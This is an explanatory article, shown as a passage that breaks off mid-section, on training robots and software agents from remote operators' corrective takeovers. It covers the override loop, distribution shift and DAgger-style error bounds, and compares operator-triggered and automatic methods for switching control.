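# Teaching an AI agent by remote override: recording an operator's corrections and using them in autonomous operation

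## What it means to teach an agent by override

Teaching by override is a way of training robots and other automated systems. A person, usually at a distance, watches the system work, takes control when it goes wrong, corrects the problem and hands control back. The system records what happened, and its developers retrain it on the record so that it can later handle the same situation alone. Most of the research concerns robot arms, but the method also suits cars and programs that operate a web browser. Researchers also use the terms interventions, takeovers, corrections and human-in-the-loop learning, which overlap a good deal.

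### The loop

An *agent* is any system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. The *operator* is the person watching the agent, and an *override* is a period when the operator's action replaces or changes the agent's own.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, built a system for recording an operator's corrections and retraining a robot's policy on them. The operator watched live video on a web page as a simulated robot arm tried to put a pod into a coffee machine. Small errors in fitting the pod into its holder ruin the attempt. While the operator held down a button on a smartphone, the arm followed the phone's movements instead of its policy. Once the hard part was over, the operator released the button and the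 policy resumed control. The system labeled each recorded step as the operator's or the policy's. After each round, the researchers combined the new data with the old, retrained the policy, and put the new version on the arm for the operator to watch. They ran three such rounds, starting from a policy trained on 30 complete demonstrations.

The switch itself is easy to write down. Let G equal 1 while the operator holds the button and 0 otherwise. At each step the robot carries out

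G × (operator's action) + (1 − G) × (policy's action),

so only one of the two ever reaches the motors. Some systems mix them instead. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, describe a system for robot hands, DexCap, whose operators can either take complete control or add a correction on top of the policy's action. Both count as overriding, because both change what the robot does at that moment.

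Suppose a small wheeled robot must drive back to its charger and dock. It chooses 10 actions a second, and each run lasts 60 seconds, or 600 steps. An operator watches 50 runs. In 25 of them the robot approaches crookedly, and the operator takes over once, for 4 seconds, to straighten it. This produces 1,000 override steps and 29,000 autonomous ones. The operator mostly watches, steering for only 100 seconds in 50 minutes.

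Each step produces one *experience*, which consists of the observation (here, perhaps, a camera image and the wheel speeds), the action executed, the next observation and any reward. During an override, the recorded action is the operator's, whatever the policy would have done. The experiences go into a *replay buffer*, from which the training program draws examples, often reusing the same ones many times. The idea goes back at least to *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992), which tested replay and teaching as two ways to speed up learning.

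*Imitation learning* trains the policy to reproduce the operator's actions, and it doesn't need rewards. *Reinforcement learning* trains the policy to choose actions that lead to more *reward*, a number attached to each step that measures how well things are going. For example, in *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a large robot policy at the company Physical Intelligence with a reward of −1 for every step, 0 for the last step of a success and a large penalty for the last step of a failure. The rewards from any moment to a successful end therefore add up to minus the number of steps left.

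*Value* is the total future reward that one can expect from a situation, or from taking a particular action in it. Say the docking robot has 100 steps to go. If it is certain to dock, the value is −100. Now say that it stands slightly askew, so that it has an 80% chance of docking and a 20% chance of ending the run off the charger, with a penalty of 1,000 for failure. The value becomes 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−1,100), or −300. A good override moves the robot from the second situation back to something like the first, and a training method that estimates values can detect the improvement. (Many methods also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by a factor such as 0.99 to the power *k*. Amin and colleagues did not.)

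### Demonstrations, stops, scores and advice

The operator could teach the docking robot from the same screen in several other ways. These differ in who chooses the next action and what is recorded.

In a full *demonstration*, the operator carries out the whole task through the agent. Companies collect such data on a large scale, and the work is monotonous. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) profiled a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoid robots. Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes, because a competent person rarely gets into difficulty. Someone who drives the docking robot neatly up to its charger fifty times produces no example of what to do from ten centimetres too far left. When the trained policy makes a small error, it arrives in a position it has no examples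 for and makes a bigger one. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts is called *distribution shift*. An override starts from wherever the agent's own errors have taken it, so it provides examples for the situations the policy handles badly.

Overrides also require little steering from the operator. A thousand override steps are shorter than two complete demonstrations of the docking task. Mandlekar and colleagues tested whether a step of override teaches more than a step of demonstration, using roughly equal amounts of each. On a task in which the simulated arm threads a rod through a ring, the starting policy succeeded 58% of the time. More demonstrations raised this to 76.7%, and overrides raised it to 87.3%. On the coffee task, with three operators, the corresponding figures were 52%, 64.9% and 87.5%.

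That gap is large, but it depended on the training method as well as the data. The winning method trained on both the robot's own steps and the operator's, and gave the operator's extra weight. When trained on the overrides alone, the threading policy reached 75.3%, no better than with demonstrations. All of these results came from simulation, and the threading task had only one operator.

An *emergency stop* interrupts the agent without replacing its action. In Mandlekar's system, tapping one button on the phone paused the policy, while holding the other took over the arm. A stop may save the charger from a collision, but the record then contains a bad approach and no better one. That record can still be useful, and Welte and Rayyes cite methods that use only the fact that a person stepped in, not what the person did, to train the agent to make interventions rarer. This helps when the operator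 is clumsy, because the agent doesn't copy poor corrections.

A *score* comes from a person who judges the agent's behaviour without steering it. In TAMER, an early framework from 2008, a person gives numerical rewards, and the agent learns to predict them and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Scores can also be comparisons. Welte and Rayyes describe how Ding and colleagues showed people pairs of movements by a simulated robot hand, asked which looked more human, and trained the hand on the answers. Scoring is appealing because the judge needs no skill at the task. Chernova and Thomaz, in *Robot Learning From Human Teachers*, add that it does not demand undivided attention. But each score contains little information. If the operator marks each docking run as a success or a failure, a failure mark covers 600 steps and doesn't show which of them spoiled the approach. The agent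 has to find that out by trial and error, which is slow on a physical robot and sometimes breaks things.

*Advice* is a suggestion about what to do that the agent considers but may not follow. Chernova and Thomaz describe learners whose human supervisors occasionally bias the choice of the next action instead of making it. In Thomaz and Breazeal's version, letting people guide the choice as well as score it improved performance by up to 50% over scores alone. Advice can also be given in words after the agent has acted. In the experiments of *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), participants watched a robot fail and then gave a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top", which the system used to update a file of skills and generate a new policy. A program has to interpret this kind of correction before the robot can act on it. A word like "left" doesn't specify how far or how fast to move,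 whereas an override supplies the wheel speeds.

When an operator only nudges the agent, an override can be hard to distinguish from advice. In practice, a nudge counts as an override if the operator's input becomes part of the executed action regardless of the policy's output.

Real systems combine these forms. Amin and colleagues first gave their robot policy demonstrations, then let it work while expert operators stepped in during some runs, and collected a success or failure label for every run. They used the labels partly because taking over disrupts the run, even experts correct unevenly, and rescuing a half-folded shirt doesn't speed up ordinary folding.

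### Why the agent's own body matters

A person could also teach by doing the task with their own hands in front of a camera. This is often quicker, but someone then has to find a mapping from the teacher's body and senses to the robot's, because a human hand has joints that a gripper lacks and a human eye registers things that a robot's camera does not. Chernova and Thomaz call this the *correspondence problem*. Any mistake in the mapping carries over into what the robot learns.

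Overriding mostly avoids the problem because the operator acts through the agent. The record contains only actions that the agent can perform and images that its own camera took. The observation after each action is just as useful, because it shows the effect of the operator's command under the agent's actual conditions. If the docking robot's left wheel slips on the tiles, the record shows how the robot moved with the wheel slipping. When the agent is a program using a browser, the operator works with the same page and the same set of commands that the program has.

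*Superpositioning of Behaviors Learned Through Teleoperation* (Campbell, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment with Robonaut, a NASA humanoid robot. The operator wore a helmet and gloves, saw through the robot's cameras and moved its arm to grasp a wrench. The robot recorded its own motor commands and sensor readings as this happened, so it did not need to convert the movements of "a far more dexterous machine, a person" into its own.

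Some mismatch remains, both in what the operator senses and in how the robot moves. Robonaut's operator felt nothing through the gloves, so the robot's force and touch readings played no part in the operator's decisions. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, lists this lack of touch among the reasons remotely controlled robots yield poor data on delicate handling, and adds that only a fraction of such data is useful. Robonaut's engineers also slowed its response under remote control, for safety and to damp the jitter of the operator's arms, which made the recorded motions slower.

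The opposite case is worse for learning. Chernova and Thomaz point out that a teacher may act on something the robot's sensors cannot detect. For example, the docking operator might have a second camera on the ceiling and steer around a cable that the robot's own camera cannot see. The record then contains a swerve with no visible cause. The policy may learn to swerve at random, or not at all, and further training on the same images will not fix it. A few researchers have restricted the operator to the robot's own camera picture to avoid this problem, but that makes the operator's job harder and probably makes some rescues impossible.

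### From remote control to correction at work

Remote control is much older than learning from it. In 1948, Raymond Goertz and Argonne National Laboratory developed a mechanical arm that let people handle radioactive material from behind a shield, but it wasn't designed to learn from its operators. By 1988, a neural network called ALVINN was learning to steer a van from recordings of human driving. Its developers encountered distribution shift. Human drivers stay near the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of getting back to it. In the early 2000s, Robonaut recorded its own signals during complete demonstrations. Grollman (2010) studied a more interactive arrangement, in which the user steers the robot by hand while getting feedback from the learner.

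The current override loop came out of an attempt to solve ALVINN's difficulty. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, which lets the learner act and then asks an expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. Mandlekar and colleagues calculated that a person would have to provide 600 labels for a single 30-second run at 20 actions a second. In 2019 Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger, in which the person takes over instead of labelling actions. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) notes that this also let the person decide when to step in, whereas DAgger's algorithm had requested the expert's input. Early applications were mostly in driving, and Mandlekar and colleagues used the approach with a phone-controlled arm on tasks that left much less room for error.

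Since then the policies have grown, and many robots now run on *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction in words and output movements. These models can attempt a wide range of tasks, but *OopsieRecover* (2026) reports that they still collide with things and drop them in regular ways. *BEE* (2026) argues that letting such a model practise freely on a real robot costs too much, and that human corrections are therefore indispensable for the few moments when a millimetre determines whether the task succeeds. In *ESI* (2026), a multimodal AI teacher supplies the corrections instead of a human. International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) reported that Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sells the services of remote human operators to companies whose robots cannot yet finish their tasks alone.

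Researchers have also come to trust the operator less. Amin and colleagues treated every human correction as a good action, which they justify only by assuming that experts always correct well. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people step in when progress stalls and that their corrections are often not the best available. *BEE* estimates how consistently people correct each dimension of a movement, then keeps the policy close to their corrections where these are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary.

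## Choosing between programming, labelling and overriding

Override isn't always the right way to teach an agent. A programmer could write rules for the hypothetical docking robot, or developers could train a network on examples that outsiders have labelled. Neither method would require anyone to watch the robot work.

### Three ways to teach one robot to dock

To dock the robot using rules, a programmer might put a lamp on the charger and have the robot turn left if the lamp is left of centre in the camera image. If the lamp is centred and more than 30 centimetres away, the robot drives forward. Any closer, it slows to 5 centimetres a second and continues until the contacts touch. The programmer supplies every rule and decides which situations matter. If the robot encounters something no rule anticipates, such as a sunlit window that looks like the lamp, it applies whichever rule fits and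 drives at the window. A great advantage of rules is that somebody can then find the line responsible and change it. Rules are probably the best choice for a fixed charger with a reliable beacon.

Hand-written programs get worse as the number of exceptions grows. Lin's 1993 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*, which used docking as one of its test tasks, argued that the real world is often too complex for people to write down good enough knowledge for a robot. *ASkDAgger* (2025) makes the related point that in an untidy environment, showing a robot what to do can be simpler than engineering a controller.

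With labelling, developers collect camera images and pay people who have never driven the robot to label each one with either a fact (the charger is here) or an action (turn left a little). When the trained network receives an image unlike any of these, it still outputs an action, usually with no sign that the action is unreliable. Anyone can inspect the images and labels, or check whether several people label the same image the same way, but no one can read the trained network like a rule.

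Labelling works best for questions that a single image can settle, such as "Where is the charger?" Many people can answer these in parallel, and none of them needs a robot. Labelling works less well for a question like "How fast should the left wheel turn?", because the answer depends on the floor and on what the wheel was doing a moment ago, and the labeller never finds out whether the answer would have worked. The labeller can also be a program. In *IndustryNav* (2025), which tests navigation in simulated warehouses, a standard route-planning algorithm, A*, supplies the correct action for each observation. Such labels take little effort to produce once the simulator exists, but a policy trained on a few warehouse layouts may not work well in a new one.

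Override needs a person who can dock the robot, a connection good enough to do it remotely, and a robot that already gets most of the way by itself, since the operator supplies actions only where the policy goes wrong. An unforeseen situation is much less of a problem during training, because the operator can deal with it and the system records how. Once the operator has left, the robot will output something in such a situation, good or bad, as the labelled network does. Developers can replay each correction and see what followed, which they can't do with a labelled image, although the policy itself is just as opaque. Override makes most sense when the skill is easier to perform than to describe and the operator can step in before a mistake does any damage.

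Developers can also combine the three methods. The docking robot could use a hand-written rule to stop its wheels at the top of a staircase, a detector trained on labelled images to find the charger, and a policy trained on overrides to drive the last half-metre.

### Lin's case for recording results

Lin argued in 1992 that a teacher's actions are more useful when the record includes their results. Lin used the term *lesson* for a series of experiences from a starting situation to a final one, whether or not the robot reaches its goal. For a taught lesson, a person takes the robot through the task, and the program stores the person's actions and the resulting changes of situation and rewards. The robot then replays taught lessons in the same way as lessons from its own attempts.

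The record includes the results of the teacher's actions, so the robot doesn't have to treat those actions as correct. It becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation if the action led to one it currently rates as good, and less likely if it led to a bad one. The docking task in the thesis had a reward of 100 for docking, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.9. If the teacher takes a detour that needs ten more actions after the first to dock, the first action is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. The first action on a route that needs only five more is worth about 59, so a robot that has found this route will prefer it, whereas a network that only copied the teacher would reproduce the detour.

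Lin saw three drawbacks in such copying. The teacher has to produce many examples, enough to cover most situations the robot will meet. When the robot meets a new situation for which it has no good strategy, a teacher must be available to provide one. And the teacher must be an expert, or the robot cannot learn the best strategy. Lin thought researchers often neglected this last problem, and added that even an expert's best action may be wrong for a robot with different sensors.

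Learning from reward avoids all three in principle, because the robot can keep improving after the lessons end. But someone has to define the reward, and the robot has to practise, which can be slow and sometimes destructive. Lin also conceded in the thesis that if the teacher always shows the best action, supervised learning seems to make better use of the examples.

The experiments gave mixed support for teaching. The first was a survival game on a 25 by 25 grid, where an agent searches for 15 pieces of food while four enemies chase it. Lin recorded two lessons by playing the game manually and collecting all the food. In the easier version, the agent moved north, south, east or west, and one network served all four directions, so whatever it learned about one direction carried over to the others. Teaching made a negligible difference in this version. In the harder version, the agent moved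 forward, back, left or right relative to its own heading, with a separate network for each. Teaching sped up learning but made an insignificant difference to final performance.

In the thesis, one kind of agent in the harder version needed 200 games to reach an average of eight pieces of food per game with the basic method, 80 when it replayed its own experiences, and 60 when it also replayed the taught lessons. Most of the reduction came from replaying its own experiences.

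By contrast, the robot failed to learn docking without a lesson. It had sonar for detecting obstacles and light sensors for finding a lamp on top of the charger. To get a tight connection, it had to line itself up accurately and then drive into the charger. Without a lesson, it quickly learned to avoid obstacles, so it avoided the charger too. After one lesson, which showed how to dock from a single starting position, it could learn the task. After four lessons, it learned rapidly.

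This result came from a simulated robot, which Lin (1991) had described a year earlier in *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning and Teaching*. When Lin repeated the experiment for the thesis with more randomness in the robot's choices, the untaught robot failed completely in only two of seven runs. In the others it eventually docked by luck, improved suddenly after a few successes, and often did as well after 300 attempts as the taught robot. So the lessons made learning faster and more dependable, but the robot could sometimes learn without them. Skills from the earlier simulator also transferred fairly well to a real robot, which reached its goals 84% of the time, compared with 96% in simulation.

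Lin's lessons were also complete demonstrations, since the teacher drove the robot from start to finish. An override produces the same kind of record, so the argument about judging actions by their results applies to it too. But we can't tell from the docking experiment whether a robot learns more from a correction in the middle of a run than from a demonstration.

### Why small errors grow

The first of Lin's drawbacks, the need for examples of nearly everything, comes from distribution shift. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples are independent and come from the same distribution. When a program that sorts photographs makes a mistake, the next photograph is unaffected, but a robot's action affects what its camera sees next. A policy can therefore match the operator on 99.9% of the images from good docking runs and still perform badly.

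*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger, shows how much this can worsen performance. Let *T* be the number of steps in a run. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot is off course and 0 if it isn't. Let π\* be the expert's policy, π the trained policy, and *J* a policy's expected total penalty over the run. Let ε be the probability that the trained policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that *the expert* meets.

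Until it first departs from the expert's choice, the trained policy does exactly what the expert would have done, so it meets only situations that the expert meets. The probability that the first departure comes at a given step is therefore no more than the error rate at that step, and over the whole run these rates add up to *T*ε. After the departure there is no telling what the policy will do, because it has no examples to go on. At worst it stays off course until the end, which costs at most *T*. Multiplying the probability of a departure by its worst cost gives

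*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T* × *T*ε = *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε.

With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, at most one run in ten contains a departure, and each departure adds at most 100 to the cost, so the average extra cost per run is at most 10. (Counting only the steps that remain after each departure would roughly halve this limit, if errors are equally likely at every step.) Doubling the length of the run raises the limit to 40. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems in which the cost does grow with the square of *T*.

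The second bound measures ε differently, as the error rate in the situations that *the trained policy* reaches. It also needs a new quantity, *u*, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards and finishes the run. Imagine a run in which the expert makes every choice, then give the steps to the trained policy one at a time, starting from the beginning. Each change matters only if the two disagree at that step, and then it adds at most *u*. Over *T* steps,

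*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε.

For the same numbers, the second bound limits the extra cost to at most 0.1*u*. If the expert can always make up for a wrong turn at a cost of 5, the limit is 0.5. If a wrong turn can send the robot down a staircase, *u* might be as large as 100 and the limit is 10 again, so the second bound is an improvement only when mistakes are recoverable.

The figures 10 and 0.1*u* can't be compared directly because the two values of ε are different quantities. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's runs might have a rate of 0.2 in situations its own mistakes lead to. So the second bound helps only if training can make the policy accurate in those situations too.

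### Labelling what the learner does

DAgger collects an expert's labels for the situations the learner reaches when it acts. The developers train a first policy on demonstrations and let it act. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding, for every situation reached, whether to agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

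The guarantee for DAgger is a little weaker than *uT*ε because it includes an additional constant, which doesn't grow with *T* but could easily exceed 0.1*u* in a run of 100 steps. The error rate ε is that of the best single policy on the data from all rounds, and it stays high if no policy of the chosen type can fit the expert's labels. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to *uT*, even with unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the basic analysis requires on the order of *u*²*T*² rounds, or 250,000 when *u* is 5 and *T* is 100. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that the bounds depend on assumptions like these and do not guarantee performance with finite data.

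In practice DAgger needed far fewer rounds. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A human expert provided the correct steering. With behaviour cloning, extra laps by the expert didn't help, because the laps were very similar and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did.

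In a second game, based on *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but this added the missing examples to the training data, and later policies learned to get free.

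The gain was smaller in a third test, where a program read handwritten words one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. The program recognised 83.6% of the letters after ordinary training and 85.5% after training with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input in this task, so errors are less likely to compound. A developer choosing a method for any task can consider how much one wrong action changes what the agent encounters next.

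The expert in DAgger can do all this without touching the controls, but taking control has clear advantages. It can prevent damage, whereas in DAgger, as *ASkDAgger* points out, a half-trained policy keeps acting while the teacher supplies labels. Taking control also tests the correction. If an expert labels an image "turn left" and the robot drives straight on, nobody learns what turning left would have done, and the kind of checking Lin proposed is impossible. An override records the turn, its result and the rest of the recovery.

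Steering for a few seconds is also more natural than answering questions about single moments. Some versions of DAgger alternate between the expert's actions and the policy's while the system runs, but *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give useful corrections. HG-DAgger avoids much of this by letting the expert decide when to switch.

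An override produces fewer labels than DAgger. For a 600-step docking run, DAgger would collect 600 labels, while a four-second override gives 40. The operator's inaction during the other 560 steps is hard to interpret, because the robot might have been doing well or the operator might not have noticed a problem yet.

The operator's corrections also change which situations the robot gets into. Once someone has straightened its approach, the robot never reaches the places where its own policy would have taken it, and DAgger's guarantee depends on collecting data in those places. Ross and colleagues analysed a version in which the expert takes each step with probability β. They showed that, over T steps, this shifts the distribution of situations by at most 2Tβ, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. With 100 steps, β has to be below 1% for this limit to be useful. The docking operator controlled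 more than 3% of the steps, in runs six times as long, and deliberately chose when to intervene. The true shift may be much smaller than this limit, and it should shrink as the robot needs less help.

Some help from the expert can even improve the data. In the *Mario* test, DAgger averaged a distance of 3,030 per stage, out of about 4,200, when the expert took half of the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. It averaged slightly less, 2,980, when the learner acted alone after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a learner acting alone spent much of the early rounds stuck in one spot, producing the same example repeatedly, and that the expert's steps got it moving again.

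### What later theory changes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the gap between behaviour cloning and methods that consult the expert during training is smaller than the quadratic bound had suggested, and that it disappears in some conditions.

One of the two factors of *T* in the bound comes from the damage a single mistake can do, and the other from converting an error rate per step into the probability of a mistake somewhere in the run. Foster and colleagues removed the second by considering whole runs instead of single steps. They analysed behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, a common training objective that heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Given enough complete demonstrations, the policy is unlikely to disagree with the expert anywhere in a run, and the probability of a disagreement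 need not rise as runs get longer. If that probability is 1%, for example, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 1.

This requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a type of policy that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical ones do. Under these conditions the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*, and no method that consults the expert can guarantee better for every problem, even if mistakes are easy to recover from.

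Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and longer runs did not make the imitators noticeably worse. But the experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same design, which guaranteed that the imitators could represent the experts. In another test, the agent had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and longer series led to worse results. The expert's behaviour also became more complex as the series grew.

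A human operator doesn't fit these conditions well. People dock a robot differently each time, and when experts vary like this, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of *T* in the worst case. Consulting the expert during training doesn't remove this worst case. The operator may also use information that the robot's policy lacks, in which case the policy cannot represent the operator exactly. With the simplest loss, any remaining mismatch brings back the extra factor of *T*, but the logarithmic loss avoids it under a stricter measure of mismatch.

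Foster and colleagues also expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that have little to do with run length. In one of their constructed problems, which they call "somewhat contrived", the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern and the second is easy to learn. An imitator trained only on demonstrations must learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to recover at the second. Similarly, in docking, if operators cross the room in many elaborate ways but always straighten up in front of the charger, a robot that learns from corrections could cross the room clumsily and concentrate on straightening up.

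The outlook is worse when actions are continuous, as wheel speeds are. A policy that should output 0.2137 metres a second will almost never output exactly that, so the first bound counts it as wrong at every step. That makes ε equal to 1 and the bound useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's, and proves that even tiny differences can grow exponentially.

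In the worst case, the error on the expert's data grows over *T* steps by a factor of at least 1.05 to the power *T*, apart from a constant, until it reaches a ceiling. Without the constant, that factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that it settles by itself after a disturbance, and the expert and the learner both respond smoothly and predictably.

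The proof uses two robots that behave identically along the expert's path but respond differently off it. Each has an expert who keeps it steady. A smooth policy that copies the expert closely along the path will be wrong for one of the robots just off the path, where its corrections push that robot further away. A learner can't tell from the demonstrations which robot it is controlling, because the expert never left the path. Adding rewards to the demonstrations doesn't help, since the result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data, including reinforcement learning on recorded runs. To benefit from Lin's approach in such a case, the robot would also need records of its own attempts.

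Simchowitz and colleagues then trained policies on a simulated system of this kind. As training went on, one policy controlled the system worse even though its error on expert data it hadn't trained on kept falling, so a developer couldn't have detected the decline from that error alone. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

In the simulations, policies did better when they chose several actions at once and carried them out before taking a new observation, which researchers call *action chunking*. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, also did better than plain behaviour cloning. If the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, even simple behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth. This holds even for a system that is unstable by itself, such as a two-wheeled robot that falls over when its motors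 stop, as long as the expert's control keeps it steady. Without that spread, unstable systems are the hardest case. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can then rule out exponential growth, whatever type of policy it uses.

These are worst cases, and many continuous tasks are easier. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues used has continuous actions, yet its imitators performed well over long runs. The result is still a good reason to collect data away from the expert's usual path, as overrides do, but nobody has proved that a few hundred human corrections would be spread widely enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

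Demonstrations can provide such data without overrides. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* describes an earlier method, DART, that collects demonstrations within a certain level of noise around the best behaviour, so that the expert has to deal with small disturbances. An operator could also start each demonstration from an awkward position. For the docking robot, it would make sense to try this first, with perhaps fifty demonstrations from deliberately crooked starts, and to save overrides for failures that nobody had thought to include.

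## Passing control between the agent and the operator

In the docking example, control switches between the agent and the operator 50 times, twice for each of the 25 overrides. Each time, a person or a rule has to determine when to switch, and the robot has to make the switch without lurching. Researchers call the person or rule that determines this the *gate*.

### Who decides when to switch

The simplest method is to let the operator decide when to take and return control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) taught a real car to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. A human driver took control by turning a spare steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. They compared this method with a version of DAgger that switches at random between the expert and the learner. They argued that a driver experiences the random switching as a lag in the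 steering and starts to overcorrect. In their simulations, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had more of the control, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. On the real car, the policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road, while the one trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, but these are too few events to show that either method is better.

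Kelly and colleagues also measured the policy's *doubt* at each takeover. They built the policy from several neural networks and measured doubt by how much the networks' outputs differed, which tends to be little in situations like those in the training data and more elsewhere. They set a threshold at the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, when the policy was closest to its final form. The finished policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from positions where its doubt was above the threshold as when it started from positions where its doubt was below it. They used the threshold only to assess the policy, but suggested that it could one day trigger a switch of control automatically.

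An operator who decides when to take control has to watch all the time, and people tire and react late, which makes an automatic trigger attractive. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the agent requests help when a situation is too novel or too risky. Novelty is again the disagreement between several networks. Risk covers familiar situations that leave little room for error, such as fitting a ring over a peg. Another network estimates the probability that the policy will reach its goal from the current situation, counting later successes slightly less, and the risk is 1 minus this estimate.

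The developer chooses a budget for how often the agent may ask for help, and the two thresholds are calculated from it. With a budget of 1%, the novelty threshold is the value that only 1% of the situations visited so far have exceeded, and the risk threshold works the same way. Each trigger has its own 1%, so the total can approach 2%. In the ring task, novelty triggered a switch in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

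ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the operator decided when to switch control. With either trigger removed, it succeeded in 49. But ThriftyDAgger also used more operator actions, 43.6 per run compared with 20.3, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

Whether ThriftyDAgger saves the operator effort depends on how long it takes to switch control. Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as the number of overrides times the sum of the switching time and the average length of an override. ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 overrides per run and the operator gate 1.49. If a switch takes *L* steps, the burdens are 0.88*L* + 43.6 and 1.49*L* + 20.3, so ThriftyDAgger's is lower only when a switch takes more than about 38 steps, and a whole run lasts at most 175 steps. This measure leaves out the effort of constant watching, which only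 the operator gate requires.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses a different trigger, which compares what the robot is about to do with what worked before. The policy plans 100 actions at a time. For every moment of each training run, the system stores the camera images, compressed into numerical form, and the 40 actions that followed. Five times a second, it finds up to 16 stored moments that look most like the present one and selects the three whose actions are closest to the start of the current plan. It searches only moments near the current stage of the task, because similar images can come from stages that need different actions.

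This gives two scores. *Visual support* measures how well the images match, judged by the worst-matching camera. *Action risk* measures how far the planned actions are from the recorded ones, judged by the worse of the robot's two arms. To set the thresholds, Tang and Zhi compute both scores on six successful demonstrations kept out of training. A plan fails if its visual support is in the lowest 5% of these scores or its action risk is in the highest 5%. After two failures in a row, control passes to the operator. Someone still has to choose the 5% cutoff, which affects how often the system calls the operator.

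Tests of the automatic gate covered seven tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes, starting with 30 demonstrations per task and adding two rounds of overrides. When the gate decided when to switch control, the average success rate rose from 30.9% to 80.0%, with about 123 seconds of operator control per task. When the operator decided, the rate reached 68.6% with 180 seconds of control, though the operator did slightly better than the gate on two of the seven tasks. Recording ten more complete demonstrations took about 465 seconds and gave a success rate of only 56.0%.

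In a separate box-opening test, Tang and Zhi moved the box by 5 centimetres, and the system called the operator at the right time in all ten runs. It raised no false alarms in ten ordinary runs, while an older monitor that relied on novelty alone raised them in nine of ten. The difference is large, but it comes from one task and one trained policy.

In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a program provides most of the help. A learned scheduler repeatedly chooses among three controllers: the policy itself, a routine that steers the gripper towards a nearby point on a successful demonstration, and a coded plan that strings together basic movements using the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler normally picks the controller with the highest estimated value, rather than calling for help at a set threshold. It bases each estimate on the task's reward minus penalties, which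 the developer has to set, for using help and for taking a long time.

A scheduler like this could keep using a dependable helper and never detect that the policy has improved. So the system regularly withholds help for a while and checks how far the policy gets along the demonstrated path. It lengthens these trials after several passes in a row and shortens them after a safety failure or a large deviation.

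Across five tasks on a real arm, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives. A human controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% in HIL-SERL, where an operator makes all the corrections. But the programs and the human together controlled 56.04% of the steps, so the robot was far from independent during training. When Lin and colleagues removed the coded plan, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Much of the operator's work has therefore moved into preparing a plan for each task, which the 0.77% doesn't include.

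### Replacing the action or nudging it

An override can be full or partial. In a partial one, the robot executes

(1 − α) × (agent's action) + α × (operator's action),

where α is the operator's share of control, from 0 to 1. (Many papers define α the other way round, as the agent's share.)

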